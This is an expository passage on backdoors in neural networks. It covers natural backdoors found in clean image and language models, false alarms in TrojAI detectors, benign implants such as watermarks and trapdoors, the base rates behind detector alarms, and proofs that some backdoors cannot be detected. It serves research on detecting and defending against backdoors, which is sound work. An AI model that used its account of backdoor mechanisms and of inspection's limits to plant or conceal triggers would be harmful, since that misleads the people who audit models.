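A detector can wrongly flag a clean model because it was trained at an unusual learning rate. Other clean models have a real flaw called a natural backdoor, a small pattern that sends almost any input to one class although nobody planted it. A search for triggers can find a natural backdoor in the same way as an implanted one.

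### How researchers find natural backdoors

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the published version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, defines a backdoor by its effect, regardless of its origin. Under this definition, an accurate network has a backdoor if a single transformation makes the network classify most images of one class, or of every class, as a target class without changing what a person sees in them.

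A computer can't easily check what a person would see, so the search limits the size of the change instead:

> minimise over g: (loss on the altered images, with the target class as the label) + λ × (size of the change / limit)ᵇ

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply near the limit. If b were 10, a change at half the limit would add 0.001λ, and a change 20% over it would add 6.2λ.

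For triggers that change pixels, g uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but both can vary from image to image. For triggers that change an image's style, g converts the image into a list of features, alters them and converts them back into an image.

Tao and colleagues downloaded 54 clean models: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 language models. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65, all of them patches. The researchers counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the implanted trigger of the same kind.

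Some of these triggers are very effective. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as the target class. The implanted patch used for comparison was five times as large. In a clean model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the answer for 90% of the test reviews.

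The table gives average success rates in the 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for triggers meant to work on every class.

| Kind of natural trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.9% |
| Faint pattern that varies by image | 95.5% |
| Change of style | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Overlay | 86.4% |
| Simulated reflection | 79.7% |
| Stripes | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 31.5% |

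These averages use the best result for each network over several target classes, so they overstate what a typical class would show. The first row is weak evidence of a defect, since it is reasonable for a network's output to change when half the picture is replaced. The last row may be more useful to an inspector because natural warps seldom work well. A warp that causes misclassification nearly every time is therefore better evidence of an implanted backdoor than a patch that does the same.

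### Natural backdoors in robust networks

Tao and colleagues repeated the search on five ImageNet networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets. At the smaller budgets, patches still worked more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5.0, the only patches that worked were too large to qualify, but the network's accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a standard network.

Natural patches, like the implanted ones that survive adversarial training, can far exceed the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 22 × 22 patch that changes each of its 1,452 colour values by 0.5 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 19.

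Style triggers behaved less predictably. They worked 20% of the time at a budget of 1.0 and 60% of the time at 3.0. Each budget had only one network, so the rise could be due to that particular network or to a luckier search.

### Tracing a trigger to the training data

Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five networks with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time. They also trained three networks on different random samples, each containing 80% of the data. Patches found on one network worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time and were mostly blue. The networks had probably learned the same accidental association between colour and class.

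An inspector who has found a working trigger can therefore try it on clean networks that other people trained on the same data. If it works there too, the data probably produced it, but if it works only on the suspect network, an implant becomes more likely. This check can fail because natural triggers don't always transfer between designs. Those from one convolutional network rarely worked on a vision transformer. It can also fail if an attacker poisoned the shared data, since every network trained on that data could then have the same implant.

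A network's response to repair may also help distinguish implanted triggers from natural ones. Neural attention distillation, which worked well against implanted triggers in Abad and colleagues' tests, hardly affected natural ones. Tao and colleagues explain that such repairs target abnormal behaviour, while natural triggers rely on features learned from ordinary data. Retraining a network on its own natural patches cut their success rate from 95% to 27%, but also lowered the network's accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%.

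### Clean models that most detectors got wrong

The TrojAI evaluators, Reese and colleagues, took each team's best detector in a round and looked for clean models that no more than half of these detectors classified correctly. Over the first 12 rounds, they found 126 such models among 1,730 clean test models (about 7%).

The share was 3% in Round 2 (2 of 72 models) and 8% in Round 3 (11 of 144), which added adversarial training. We would expect an increase if robustness causes false alarms, but with so few models it could easily be chance.

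To find out what the misjudged models had in common, the evaluators tested one training setting at a time:

1. Record how the setting, such as the perturbation budget, varies among the misjudged models.
2. Draw 10,000 random groups of the same size from the round.
3. Measure how far the misjudged models differ from the random groups, and how far the random groups differ from one another.
4. Call the setting significant if the misjudged models are more unusual than 95% of the random groups.

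In Round 4, the perturbation budget was the only setting that passed the test. Most of the six misjudged models had the largest budget available. This is weak evidence on its own, because testing 20 irrelevant settings would produce one such result on average. But the 36 misjudged models in Round 5, which used text models, also tended to have larger budgets. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible data sources, so the training data may also have contributed to the errors.

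Reese and colleagues list stronger adversarial training as a general trend among the misjudged models, though it didn't appear in every round. Many other clean models had the same settings and weren't misjudged. The comparison therefore supports a link between robustness and false alarms but doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Do natural weaknesses cause the false alarms?

A natural backdoor would explain why several different detectors flag the same clean model. Reese and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by optimising patches against the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11. They tried three patch sizes, placed on the sign and in the background, and ran each attack five times per model with a randomly chosen source class.

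The patches worked about as often in clean models as in backdoored ones, except that small patches on the sign, which resembled the implanted triggers, worked more than 80% of the time in some backdoored models. When such a patch was applied to a class that had an implanted trigger, it led to that trigger's target class in 73% of cases, so the search had evidently rediscovered the backdoor. After the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with implanted triggers in this way, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the implanted triggers worked almost every time.

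Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses exist in these models but are milder than implanted ones, and that they don't seem to have distorted the programme's scores. That seems at odds with the 93.8% success rate of a tiny patch on a downloaded ImageNet classifier. The difference may be due to the models, which had varying amounts of adversarial training, or to the search, which tried only five source classes per model for each kind of patch.

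Round 11 also provided little evidence about what causes false positives, because most teams misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. The programme lists among its lessons that natural weaknesses often led to false positives, but this experiment can't confirm that.

A later chapter section proposes a more direct test. It scores how much a model's error rate changes with some property that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day in a satellite photograph:

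> score = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates on two groups of images of the same class, n and n′ are the sizes of the groups, and p\* is the error rate over both groups combined. If a model gets 40 of 100 morning images and 200 of 1,000 other images wrong, the score is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.043, or about 4.6.

In a real satellite-image classifier, photographs of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had an absolute score of 14.3. The evaluators kept the largest score from many possible time windows, which inflates it somewhat. They suggest comparing such scores with detectors' false-positive rates over many clean models but leave this to future work, so it is still unknown whether natural weaknesses predict false positives.

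### Implants with a harmless purpose

Correctly detecting a backdoor doesn't prove sabotage, because backdoors also have legitimate uses. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) lists several. A developer can train a secret trigger into a network to prove ownership of a stolen copy. A dataset's publisher can mark it so that networks trained on it respond to a known pattern. A user can leave a similar trace in their data to check whether a company has really deleted it.

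*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) implants triggers, called trapdoors, as a defence against adversarial examples. An attacker who follows the network's gradients tends to find the trapdoor, because it is the easiest route to the wrong class. The resulting image produces activations similar to the trapdoor's, so the defender can recognise it by the cosine similarity of its activations to a stored record.

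With a trapdoor for every class, this method caught at least 94% of adversarial examples from each of six attacks, across four image sets. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. Two later attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, weakened it considerably.

Trapdoors and malicious backdoors are trained in the same way and leave the same kind of shortcut. Neural Cleanse missed the trapdoors in these networks only because every class had one, so none stood out. A better detector would find them and correctly flag them as implanted triggers.

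Scans can also miss ownership marks, so finding nothing doesn't show that a model is unmarked. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ordinary Neural Cleanse detected none of the marks. A version adapted to look for them flagged 6 of 60 marked models and 11 of 60 clean ones, so its results couldn't be used to identify marked models. The marks in *OVLA* (2023) require a secret key for the weights, and Neural Cleanse found no small trigger in either the marked or the clean networks.

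Some implants reverse the usual pattern by making a network accurate only when the trigger is present. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Backdoor*, use a device-specific trigger to lock a network to its owner's hardware. They train it on triggered images with their true labels and ordinary images with random wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, one such network was 94.1% accurate with the trigger and 6.0% without it, so a stolen copy used without the owner's device is less accurate than guessing.

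Since protective and malicious triggers can use the same mechanism, an inspector has to establish intent from other evidence, such as the trigger's effect and provenance. A trigger that unlocks correct answers is much easier to explain as protection than one that makes a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A developer who documented an ownership mark before releasing the model, and can show how to verify it, has a much better case than one who mentions it only after an inspector finds a trigger. A genuine mark may still be dangerous if it forces wrong answers and an outsider learns the trigger.

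Removing every implant could also destroy marks that the owner wants to keep. *BackFlush* (2026), a method for language models, is therefore designed to remove the backdoor while leaving the owner's mark verifiable.

### What a positive result is worth

When backdoors are rare, most of the models a detector flags can be clean. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 models have a malicious backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 990 of the 9,900 others, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged models would be backdoored.

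Now suppose that all the models are robust and the detector wrongly flags 40% of those without a backdoor. It still catches the same 90, but it also flags 3,960 others, so only about 2% of the flagged models are backdoored. In general,

> share of flagged models that are backdoored = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

where q is the share of all models that are backdoored, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

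| Models that are backdoored | False-positive rate | Flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 40% | 36% |

The last two rows show that an alarm from the same detector deserves far more attention when the model comes from a source where a fifth of the models are backdoored.

A second detector could help. If it had the same 90% and 10% rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 45% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored, even with only 1% backdoored overall. Combining real detectors probably helps less, because they share some mistakes, such as those on the clean models that misled half or more of the TrojAI teams.

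A negative result is more reassuring in this example. At the lower false-positive rate, only 0.1% of unflagged models are backdoored, and at the higher rate, 0.2% are. These figures assume that the detector catches 90% of the backdoors attackers use, including kinds that nobody has tested it on.

### What inspection can't rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this kind of result to a restricted class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

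An inspector therefore can't certify that an arbitrary network has no backdoor. But detectors still find many backdoors that attackers create by poisoning data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, and point to the success of spectral signatures.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on what an attacker can hide when information about the trigger reaches the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the network has to learn a rule that separates triggered inputs from others, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to learn that rule. If the attacker's procedure misses 2% of triggered inputs and misfires on 1% of the others, the expected overall error rate of the defender's copy is at most 2%.

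This result is about reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. The defender must already have examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack.

Comparison with reference models is also still useful, but mainly when it finds a difference. If a trigger works on a suspect robust network but fails on several clean ones with the same design, data and adversarial training, robustness and the data are unlikely explanations. If the suspect network looks the same as the references, the inspector has ruled out only the kinds of backdoor that the comparison can reveal.

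Training records can supply information that the finished weights don't. An accurate record of the data and settings can explain an odd measurement, and it lets others repeat the training or examine the data for poison. But an attacker can falsify a written record, so a buyer may want proof that the training happened as described.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods that would let a developer prove this. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and code, and producing it would take considerably more work than the training. Such a proof suits a buyer who specifies the training method and pays somebody else to run it. If the developer also chooses the method, as is usual when someone downloads a finished model, proving that the training followed the method doesn't rule out that the method was designed to plant a backdoor.
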